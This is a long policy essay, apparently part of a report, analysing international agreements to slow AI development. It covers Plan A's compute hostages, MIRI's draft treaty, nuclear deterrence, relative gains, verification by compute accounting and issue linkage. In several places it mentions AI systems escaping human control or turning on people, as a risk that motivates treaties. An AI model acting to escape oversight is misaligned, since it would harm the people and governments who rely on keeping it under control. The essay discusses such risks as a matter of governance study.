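A treaty branch can include a decisive lead if leaders on both sides also believe that the winner might well lose control of its AI. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo said that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. He called this risk a major difference from nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off by accident and destroy their owner. A president who believes the winner would gain a decisive lead but thinks the engineers can keep control still faces the prisoner's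 dilemma.

Successful alignment research could cause the same problem. Plan A allows a decade for this research, and if it goes well, the chance of losing control falls. In the example above, a fall from 20 to 5 percent turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would then have good reason to think it could win the race safely, and the planned handover to AI might still be several years away.

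### Would nuclear weapons keep the game going?

A win is decisive only if the loser has no chance of retaliating. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make such a win possible against a country with nuclear weapons. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues.

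Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make an invasion far too dangerous. By the same reasoning, AGI could make one country's economy many times larger than its rival's without enabling it to conquer that rival. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

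To escape this, a country with AGI would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The rival could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide weapons in the oceans or in the attacker's own country. Cyberattacks would probably disable command systems only for a time. A nearly perfect defence would be similarly hard to build, because the rival could send missiles on unpredictable paths or smuggle bombs in. Fearon makes an exception for an AI capable of something like mind control, but thinks such an AI would raise many worries besides nuclear weapons.

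If Fearon is right, both the chance of a decisive win and the prize are smaller in the repeated game. If nuclear weapons cut the prize from 10 a round to 4, a government would need a 59 percent chance of winning, rather than 20 percent, before it cheated. The loser could still do terrible damage, so the winner would have to keep bargaining with it.

The argument gives more support to the claim that the race repeats than to the case for a treaty. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring the kind of military leap that justifies panic or very costly policies, and Plan A is a very costly policy. He also expects AGI to help states seize or defend less vital territory, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own. If the danger is a misaligned AI, the survival of both countries' missiles offers little protection.

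Leaders must also share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to become safe from nuclear retaliation might attack first. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. States can reduce that fear by making their nuclear forces harder to destroy, but doing so could start another arms race.

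### Does it matter who gains more?

Up to this point, each state has cared only about its own payoff. The realist Joseph Grieco objected to this in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988), a critique of liberal institutionalism. Because a partner today may be an enemy tomorrow, he argued, a state also minds if the partner gains more. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how sensitive it is to the gap.

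This makes restraint harder to sustain in the repeated game. With k equal to 1, cheating a partner who holds back is worth 5 + 5, or 10, because the cheater also values being ahead. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint therefore rises from 0.5 to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78. Some mutually beneficial deals also become unacceptable. If an agreement gives A 3 and B 6, A values it at 0, which is less than the 1 it gets from racing.

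Plan A would produce such a gap. Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, writes in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040, their shares are 35 and 20 percent. Both countries have far more compute than before, but the American advantage shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. China would also catch up in algorithms, since companies have to publish their research.

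Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell replied to Grieco's kind of argument in 1991. In "Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation", Snidal showed that concern for relative gains blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states and they care about little else. With even a few more states, a state that refuses a beneficial agreement falls behind those that accept it, so the same concern can push states to cooperate. In "Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory", Powell modelled states that want only absolute gains but can use an advantage from an agreement to attack. Cooperation collapses if war would do the attacker little enough damage, but if war would be too damaging to be a real option, the states can cooperate even when one gains more.

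Snidal's answer offers little support for cooperation in the AI scenarios. Two main players can agree on rules and spot cheating more easily than a larger group, but relative gains also hinder cooperation most when there are only two. They would matter less in a world with several leading AI powers, and Plan A is meant to let other countries catch up. Powell's answer is more useful because it makes the problem depend on whether an advantage in AI could win a war, rather than on what states want. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the United States has less to fear from a deal that lets China gain more.

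### A longer future also makes for harder bargaining

The repeated game begins after the states have agreed on terms. In "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" (1998), Fearon pointed out that states must first choose among many possible agreements, and that a long shadow of the future makes this harder because the longer a deal will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms.

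Suppose two agreements are possible. One gives A a payoff of 4 per round and B a payoff of 2, and the other gives A 2 and B 4. Until the states agree, they race and get 1 each. A can accept the worse deal now or hold out for one more round, hoping B gives in. At a discount factor of 0.75, the lowest at which the side with the worse deal would keep the agreement, holding out is the better choice for A if B is more than about 17 percent likely to give in. At 0.9, a chance of about 6 percent is enough. If both governments reason this way, they may keep racing for many rounds, although each would prefer either deal to the race.

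An AI agreement could greatly raise these stakes. In Plan A, the terms determine how much compute each country has when AI transforms its economy, and perhaps its position after superintelligence arrives. Neither government would want to concede much at the start. But they have little time, because superintelligence is only a year away in the scenario. That deadline might force an agreement, since every month of bargaining brings the danger closer. It would also give a government a reason to hold out if it thought its rival was more frightened and would give in first.

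### Plan A's compute hostages

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project tries to make the AI race repeat by ensuring that a country that cheats loses the compute it would need to win. The project does not assume that the race will repeat by itself.

Under the arrangement Forethought describes, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. If China discovers that the United States has broken the deal, it stops the messages and destroys the American data centres, and the United States can do the same to China. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", roughly matching what it had before the deal, which are not exposed to this threat.

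Kokotajlo explained the purpose on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, they would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Destroying the newer data centres would return them roughly to where they were before the deal. In the repeated game, this would reduce the chance that cheating leads to a decisive win. The plan treats hidden chips as a separate and slower danger. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculated that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the 1.5 percent of compute that inspectors might miss.

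The hostages are necessary because the plan makes cheating more valuable every year. Forethought calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also use all the published algorithms the agreement had banned.

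Forethought mainly worries that a government would not carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's compute. In the simple repeated game, the punishment for cheating is to race, which a cheated state would want to do anyway. Destroying compute, however, also hurts the state that does it. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. China would go from having more than half of America's compute to having one-tenth, from the chips in cold storage. Forethought points out that the fear of retaliation that stops a government from firing in nuclear deterrence could stop a government from punishing the cheat in Plan A.

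A government would carry out the threat only if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was worse than losing most of its economy. A new president might take several days to decide, by which time the cheat could have won. Forethought suggests programming very reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. It also proposes banning new compute and letting AI advance slowly through better software, which would leave less to destroy. But software is easier to steal for a secret project, and progress through more compute is probably safer, so Forethought is unsure which approach is better overall.

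In the discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author argued that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles and bombers, and each side knows the other has it. No comparable signal would show that an AI was about to escape control, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. He concluded that leaders would think the compute held hostage was less likely to be destroyed to stop a dangerous AI and more likely to be destroyed for some other reason. For instance, China might destroy everyone's compute if its own economy depended on it less, or an unstable American president might do so on impulse.

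The earlier reply from a Plan A author, that even muddling through would improve on the status quo, addressed the complaint about missing rules but not the problem of the signal. Tying destruction to a breach of the agreement, such as a disabled monitor or a locked-out inspector, would give governments something more definite to act on than a judgement that an AI had become dangerous. But a monitor can also fail by accident, and if AI systems controlled the response, as Forethought suggests, nobody would have time to check whether it had.

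## Can states check limits on AI without exposing their secrets?

Inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn how to defeat it in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain why these agreements are rare, because a state could end that fear by letting the other side's inspectors go anywhere at any time. Even states that mean to comply rarely offer this, because the inspectors would learn too much about their military weaknesses.

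An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements, which the two political scientists call transparency and security. Transparency means that inspections have a good enough chance of catching cheating. Security means that the inspecting state doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

### How much inspection does a deal need?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and the other rewards it for not doing so. Let τ be the chance that the second state detects secret arming in a given round, λ the chance that a round of arming produces the weapon, and k the cost of trying. S is what the two states together gain from having a deal, which is also the most the second can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than under punishment. With δ as the discount factor, the first state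 will not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward that a state can expect to lose by cheating, either because the monitors catch it or because the finished weapon reveals that it cheated. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.05. If a round of arming has a 10 percent chance of success, the monitors need at least a 38 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, they need at least a 93 percent chance. Technologies that states can develop quickly therefore need much closer monitoring, which is a problem for limits on AI.

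When spies and satellites are enough to verify compliance, states can sign what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which has no inspectors. Otherwise the state that might arm has to admit inspectors, and the second requirement applies. The inspecting state could break the deal and use what it has learned, and the inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm. If those two options are together worth more than the deal, one side will take its option. When a little more transparency greatly reduces the inspected state's security, no level of inspection satisfies both governments.

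In the model, if inspection revealed compliance and nothing else, the two states could always make a deal, even if one of them could quickly build a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of any cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. That would remove much of the difficulty that a decisive lead creates for an AI treaty. But the result assumes that the deal itself does not make cheating more dangerous, and Plan A's growing stock of chips makes cheating more dangerous every year.

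### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003, largely to end them. American intelligence could not watch Iraq well enough from outside. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it learned of most of the biological one only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Thorough inspection could have settled whether the programmes continued, but the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The most important sites were the palaces where Saddam lived and the offices of the agency that hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. Iraq obstructed visits almost only at such places, mainly to protect Saddam, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

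The same ambiguity would arise with AI. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders refuse to let Americans examine DeepCent-2, and the Americans could not tell from the refusal alone whether the leaders were hiding a dangerous model or only protecting a valuable one.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told the two apart, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain refused to accept inspection. Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and if inspectors had revealed this, France would have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. American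 officials feared that inspection would let Japan learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons they could count by satellite. The main exception in Coe and Vaynman's account is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept them at home. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could show whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

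Coe and Vaynman chose these three cases to differ in period, weapons and type of state, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show that governments worried about the problem in private, where they had little reason to invent excuses, but three cases are too few to show how often it is decisive.

The cases also suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state was complying, provided that neither side could infiltrate its staff, as the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq. Better sensors reduce the need for inspectors. Open societies are easier to watch from outside, but China is much less open than the United States and would have more to lose from admitting inspectors.

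### Is AI in a "dead zone" for arms control?

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but some are much easier to limit than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second, which they call integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. The table gives examples of each combination.

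| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range rockets from 1970: limits, at first without inspectors | Warships and aircraft: limits, with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits, with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970: almost no limits |

The bottom right cell is the "dead zone", where states need close inspection but it would expose too many of their secrets. Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five fell into the dead zone at some point, and only one of these led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

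Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can enter the zone where states struggle to check limits without exposing secrets. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily. By the late 1970s, the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or wreck it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not prove that it was harmless.

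Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because a military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and because AI is spreading through both armies and economies. To check limits on AI, states would have to show each other the inner workings of their systems, and even a limited inspection might reveal much about other weapons or products.

This conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. The 24 technologies are weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and the study leaves out components and technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity, to which Vaynman and Volpe themselves compare AI. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile limits of the 1970s, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. In the later study, Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the fact that military missiles moved into underground silos while rockets for space exploration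 stayed on large, visible launch pads. If governments can make a technology easier to inspect by changing how they use it, AI need not stay in the dead zone.

A more important objection is that the treaties in the AI scenarios cover more than military AI. Plan A and MIRI's halt restrict all large-scale AI development, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell a military model from a civilian one. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A broad AI treaty also makes cheating easier to recognise but gives up civilian benefits. Inspections could still expose secrets, because inspectors in a data centre are close to valuable models, data and code.

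### A cartel of states and companies

In a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping AI weapons visibly different from civilian AI, because they expect limits on AI itself to fail. The leading states and companies would form a cartel that set rules for military systems, which might, for instance, have to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips, or work on networks with no connection to civilian ones. The cartel would audit its members and share advanced military AI only with allies that followed the rules.

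Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could buy only from members. Firms also fear exclusion from a regulated market, as American chemical companies did when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. States could make membership less burdensome by providing enforcement that companies could not organise themselves.

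The proposal depends on conditions listed in a footnote to the chapter. Members must not be able to keep a secret lead for long, or gain a large advantage from one. The first state to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals, and the rules must not expose companies' private information. Vaynman and Volpe think these conditions could hold because they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time.

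The AI Futures Project assumes nearly the opposite, that a lead of a few months could be decisive. If so, the cartel would fail Vaynman and Volpe's own test. The cartel could work if they are right, but then one of the main reasons for an ambitious treaty disappears. A cartel might make an arms race more predictable, but it would not limit how capable AI became, so a civilian laboratory could build a misaligned superintelligence without breaking the cartel's rules.

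### Accounting for every large use of compute

The case that states can check limits on AI starts with hardware, because companies need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model. Electricity has too many other uses for its consumption to be a good sign of AI training, and algorithms are hard to track because they take up almost no space.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe compute accounting, a method meant to show that legal activities explain all large-scale use of AI chips. They define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Owners first declare their large clusters of chips and what they used them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things.

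1. **The declared work really happened as described.** Inspectors can pick random segments of a training run, repeat them on chips they trust, and compare the results.
2. **The declared work was legal.** They can test the finished model for dangerous abilities, or search its training data for forbidden material.
3. **The declared chips did nothing else.** They can estimate from power use how much work the chips did, and compare this with the work in the declaration.
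4. **There are no other large clusters.** They can follow chips from the factory to the data centre, and later to the scrapyard.

If all four checks hold, no large violation is possible. But a government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest one. If three checks would each catch a violation 95 percent of the time and the fourth only 40 percent, the whole system would catch that government only about 40 percent of the time.

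The third check works like an audit. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days. Its owner declares that a training run used 700,000 chip-days and answering customers used another 250,000. Inspectors have to find out whether the chips were idle for the remaining 50,000. If their estimate of the total could be wrong by 5 percent, they cannot rule out a secret project that used 500 chips throughout. In a data centre with a million chips, the same error could hide a project using 50,000 chips. This is why Baker and colleagues think outside measurements suit an early agreement better than a later one, when less compute might be enough to do harm.

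Inspectors could test models and data without reading them by using a small "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both governments secure. The inspecting side supplies the machines, so it knows that the tests have not been rigged. The inspected side controls the room and everything that leaves it, and might let out only the word "pass" or "fail". The exit sensor in the 1987 missile treaty used the same principle and revealed only the answer to a single question. If trusted clusters work, they weaken Vaynman and Volpe's claim that states would have to disclose their algorithms and data to prove compliance.

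Inspection is also safest where the thing to be counted is far from other secrets, so a government would lose less by admitting inspectors to a commercial data centre than to a military base. Plan A and MIRI's draft both move chips into known sites used for little else. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, which leaves fewer secrets for inspectors to steal but forces the leading country to give away the knowledge that keeps it ahead.

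### Which methods exist?

Baker and colleagues found six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. A complete version of any layer could cover all four checks, so using several would give inspectors a backup if one failed. The table shows how developed each layer was as of July 2025.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Early versions on sale, probably possible to hack |
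| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Mostly a design; the strongest version needs new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals for comparison with declarations | Mostly a design; parts of the analysis remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Familiar and quick to start |
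| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Familiar and quick to start |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other's programmes | In use already |

The technical layers promise more precision than the human ones, which are available sooner. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The British government's AI Security Institute used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. Everyone in the pilot wanted the test to work, whereas checks under a treaty between rivals must work even when a government owns the chips, employs excellent engineers and wants to deceive the inspectors.

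Chips have a poor record against such attackers. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware fault after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million high-end chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems because engineers can attach them to existing machines and design them for security alone. But governments might need millions of them, and each side would want to be sure the other had not turned them into spying equipment.

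The human layers depend on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A secret project of that size would have trouble keeping all its staff quiet. A smaller project with carefully chosen and closely watched staff might stay secret, and the number of people needed is falling as AI takes over more of the programming and research. Baker and colleagues expect that projects will still need some people, such as managers and maintenance workers.

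Plan A leaves little time to turn designs for verification tools into working ones. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, the technology would take one to two years to develop, but the president proposes the agreement only a year before superintelligence is expected. Unless governments had started the work earlier, the agreement would have to rely at first on human inspectors, informers and spies, or begin with a pause that no one could yet fully verify.

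### Thresholds and inspections in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows what rules the inspectors might enforce. It measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have barred the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

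Nobody could legally keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 would take 18 days to reach the threshold at which training must be monitored and about five years to reach the threshold at which it is banned. The limit on chips would therefore help enforce the ban, but would do less to stop people from evading monitoring.

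Governments would look for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, data on power use and inspections of suspicious sites. Once the chips were in monitored places, inspectors would first check whether they were being used to run existing models or train new ones. MIRI wants security features in the chips to eventually do much of this monitoring. Until then, inspectors would have continuous physical access.

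The draft puts less weight on secrecy than Baker and colleagues do, and lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks states would have to accept. Its ban on research into better general-purpose algorithms would be even harder to check without intrusion, because such research needs far less equipment than training. MIRI thinks the number of people with the necessary skills is in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. But this ban comes closer to the dead zone than anything else in the draft, because inspectors would be asking a rival's best scientists what they were working on, and many of those scientists might also know military secrets.

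### The chips that nobody finds

Plan A would track an estimated 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited data centres that the summary calls "whitesites". The remaining 1.5 percent would leave 15,000 chips untracked for every million in the world. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, and 1.5 percent of those is about 60,000. The world's stock has grown quickly since. If it reached the equivalent of 40 million H100s, a round number for illustration, the equivalent of 600,000 H100s would be untracked.

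Even 60,000 H100s together could complete a training run at MIRI's upper limit in about 12 hours. Doing this in secret would be hard, since the missing chips would probably be scattered among many places and owners, and not all would be working. A government would have to gather them, power them and staff the project without anyone noticing. Still, 1.5 percent of the stock is far more than the few thousand chips that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

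Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the treaty. The AI Futures Project asks whether a cheater could overtake everyone else. Under Plan A, the open projects keep advancing with nearly all the world's chips, so a secret project with 1.5 percent of them would struggle to catch up. MIRI worries about anyone building superintelligence at all, and argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A halt would also stop the open projects, so even a slow secret project would eventually pass them.

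### How quickly must cheating come to light?

The earlier payoffs (5 for cheating, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing) and a discount factor of 0.9 show how much delay an agreement can survive. Suppose that a round is a fixed period, such as three months, and that A cheats for n rounds before B notices and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth

5(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) + 0.9ⁿ/(1 − 0.9) = 50 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ

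Restraint is worth 30 to A, so A keeps the agreement only if 0.9ⁿ is at least one half, where n is the number of rounds B takes to notice cheating. This value is 0.53 for six rounds and 0.48 for seven. A holds back if B would notice within six rounds, because cheating is then worth at most 28.7, but cheats if B would need seven, because cheating is then worth 30.9. If each round lasts three months, the inspectors have a year and a half to detect cheating.

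If B's chance of noticing A's cheating is the same in every round, about 11 percent is enough to deter A. On these numbers, verification can work even if it is fairly slow and unreliable, with no certainty of success by a particular date.

The possibility of a decisive lead changes this. Suppose each round of cheating also gives A some chance of winning the race permanently, and that winning is worth 10 a round, as in the earlier example.

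| Chance of a decisive win per round of cheating | B must notice within |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 rounds |
| 2% | 4 rounds |
| 5% | 2 rounds |
| 10% | 1 round |
| 20% | Too late even after 1 round |

If the AI Futures Project is right that hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, the chance of one in the early rounds is close to zero, and inspectors have time to find the chips. If a government instead cheated openly with its declared chips and locked the inspectors out, they would notice within days, but the government might then be able to use most of its compute. Faster detection helps against this only if the other side can also respond in time, which is the purpose of Plan A's threat to destroy data centres.

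### Better algorithms, distillation and smuggling

Counting chips works only as long as dangerous AI needs many of them. MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years and less than one chip in ten years. Sixteen chips running for a year can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's upper limit. After about 18 months of progress, the same run could produce a model as capable as one trained at the limit today.

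Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a treaty's thresholds obsolete with little warning. The estimate covers the years before AI did much AI research, and progress may be faster now that it does.

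Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot stop a given level of AI ability from eventually spreading. They see it as a way to oversee the newest systems and gain time to prepare defences before others can copy those systems. MIRI rejects this because it doubts that any defence would work against superintelligence, so its proposal has to ban the research. Plan A assumes that untrackable compute will not be feasible for about ten years, roughly as long as its agreement has to last. If algorithms improve faster than expected, or alignment takes longer, states could still need the agreement after they have lost the means to check it.

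The United States and China were in dispute over both distillation and chip smuggling in 2026. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can acquire much of the stronger one's ability with far less computation, so a limit based on training FLOP would allow a more capable model than the number suggests. Inspectors who could check the training data might recognise distillation, but they would not be inspecting a small enough project. Distillation threatens a country's lead more than it threatens a worldwide halt, because it mostly spreads abilities that already exist. A secret project could still undermine a halt by using distillation to reach the permitted frontier with less computation and saving its chips for going further.

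Smuggling complicates the fourth check, on undeclared clusters. Inspectors would have to find every chip that changed hands illegally before the treaty began, and their starting inventory may be wrong by more than 1.5 percent. However, smuggling would probably be easier to control under a treaty than it is now. The United States imposes its export controls unilaterally, and the Chinese government has little reason to help enforce them. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to register their chips, and each would want to stop private buyers who might endanger everyone. But neither could be relied on to stop a shipment it had ordered itself. To catch such shipments, inspectors would need to track each chip's location from the factory onwards, starting before most of the chips were made.

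## Can restraint on AI be traded for other things states want?

Even perfect inspection gives the country in the lead no reason to sign a treaty. Inspectors can assure the leader that its rival is complying, but the leader still gives up an advantage. Issue linkage can give it a reason to sign, because the rival can offer a concession on something else in return for the leader's restraint.

### How two bad deals can make a good one

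In "An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations" (1979), the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued that linking issues can benefit both sides when the gains on each issue alone would go mainly to one of them. Earlier writers had mostly treated linkage as pressure, in which a state uses its strength on one issue to extract concessions on another.

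Suppose a cap on AI would leave the leading country 2 points worse off and the follower 5 points better off. A promise by the follower to supply minerals would leave the leader 4 points better off and the follower 2 points worse off.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI | −2 | +5 |
| Supply of minerals | +4 | −2 |
| Both together | +2 | +3 |

The leader rejects the cap alone and the follower rejects the mineral deal alone, but both prefer the package to no agreement because each gives up something the other values more. Cash would also work, since any payment between 2 and 5 would make the cap acceptable to both. But governments rarely pay each other openly for security concessions, partly because voters would object, so they offer a concession on another issue instead.

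Linkage also helps with enforcement. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and either side can stop cooperating if the other cheats. A leader that breaks the cap gets 4 instead of 2 for one year, because the minerals still arrive, and then 0 once the follower cuts them off. In this repeated game, the leader keeps the cap if its discount factor is at least (4 − 2)/(4 − 0), or 0.5. The follower, which might stop the minerals while the cap still holds, needs a discount factor of at least 0.4. Without the minerals, even a very patient leader would drop the cap, because it loses 2 every year the cap lasts.

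This works only if the follower delivers the minerals in instalments. If it delivered them all at the start, the leader could keep them and abandon the cap. The leader might also reject the deal if it cared strongly about relative gains, since the follower gains 1 more than it does. In Grieco's formula, it would do so if k, its sensitivity to the gap, were above 2.

James Sebenius's "Negotiation Arithmetic" (1983) showed that adding an issue or a party to a negotiation can destroy a possible agreement as well as create one. Suppose the follower also demands that the leader stop selling arms to an ally, which would leave the leader 3 worse off and the follower 1 better off. The whole package is now worth −1 to the leader, so the leader rejects it. If the follower insists on the demand for domestic reasons, both lose a deal they would have accepted without it.

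The political scientist Ernst Haas studied why negotiators link issues. In "Why Collaborate?" (1980), he distinguished tactical linkage, in which parties join unrelated issues to get a better bargain, from substantive linkage, in which they join issues because they share an understanding of how one affects the other. Fragmented linkage falls between the two: a coalition shares a broad goal but is unsure how the issues fit together. Haas expected tactical linkages to be the least stable, because nothing holds them together once the parties stop benefiting from the exchange. Trading minerals for a cap on AI would be a tactical linkage. Trading chips for inspections would be closer to a substantive one, provided both governments believed that large amounts of unmonitored compute were dangerous.

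### What tests of linkage have found

Signed treaties alone cannot show that linkage works, because failed negotiations may have included linkage offers just as often. Paul Poast addressed this problem in "Does Issue Linkage Work?" (2012), a study of European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945. He combined original data on failed negotiations with an existing database of signed alliances, then matched negotiations that included an offer of trade concessions with similar ones that did not. Such offers substantially raised the chance of an agreement. However, matching removes only measured differences, and governments may have offered trade concessions mainly when they already expected to succeed.

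In "International Institutions and Issue Linkage" (2004), Christina Davis statistically analyzed American farm trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. She found that Japan and Europe opened their agricultural markets further when the negotiations formally tied farming to industrial goods. Her case studies suggest that this link gives manufacturers who want to export a reason to press their government to give way on farming. In talks about food alone, farmers lobby hard against imports and few other groups care.

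Both studies support the theory, but in easier conditions than an AI treaty would face. The governments Poast studied were seeking help from one another, usually against someone else. Those Davis studied were allies exchanging concessions on one kind of trade for concessions on another, often within GATT. Neither study shows that a state will give up a military advantage over its main rival in return for cheaper goods.

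Davis's explanation suggests that negotiators would need a powerful domestic group that gains from the package. A cap on AI would hurt the American companies that build the most advanced models. American chipmakers might support a treaty that reopened the Chinese market to them, but not if it reduced worldwide demand for their chips by more than they gained in China.

### How a package can fail

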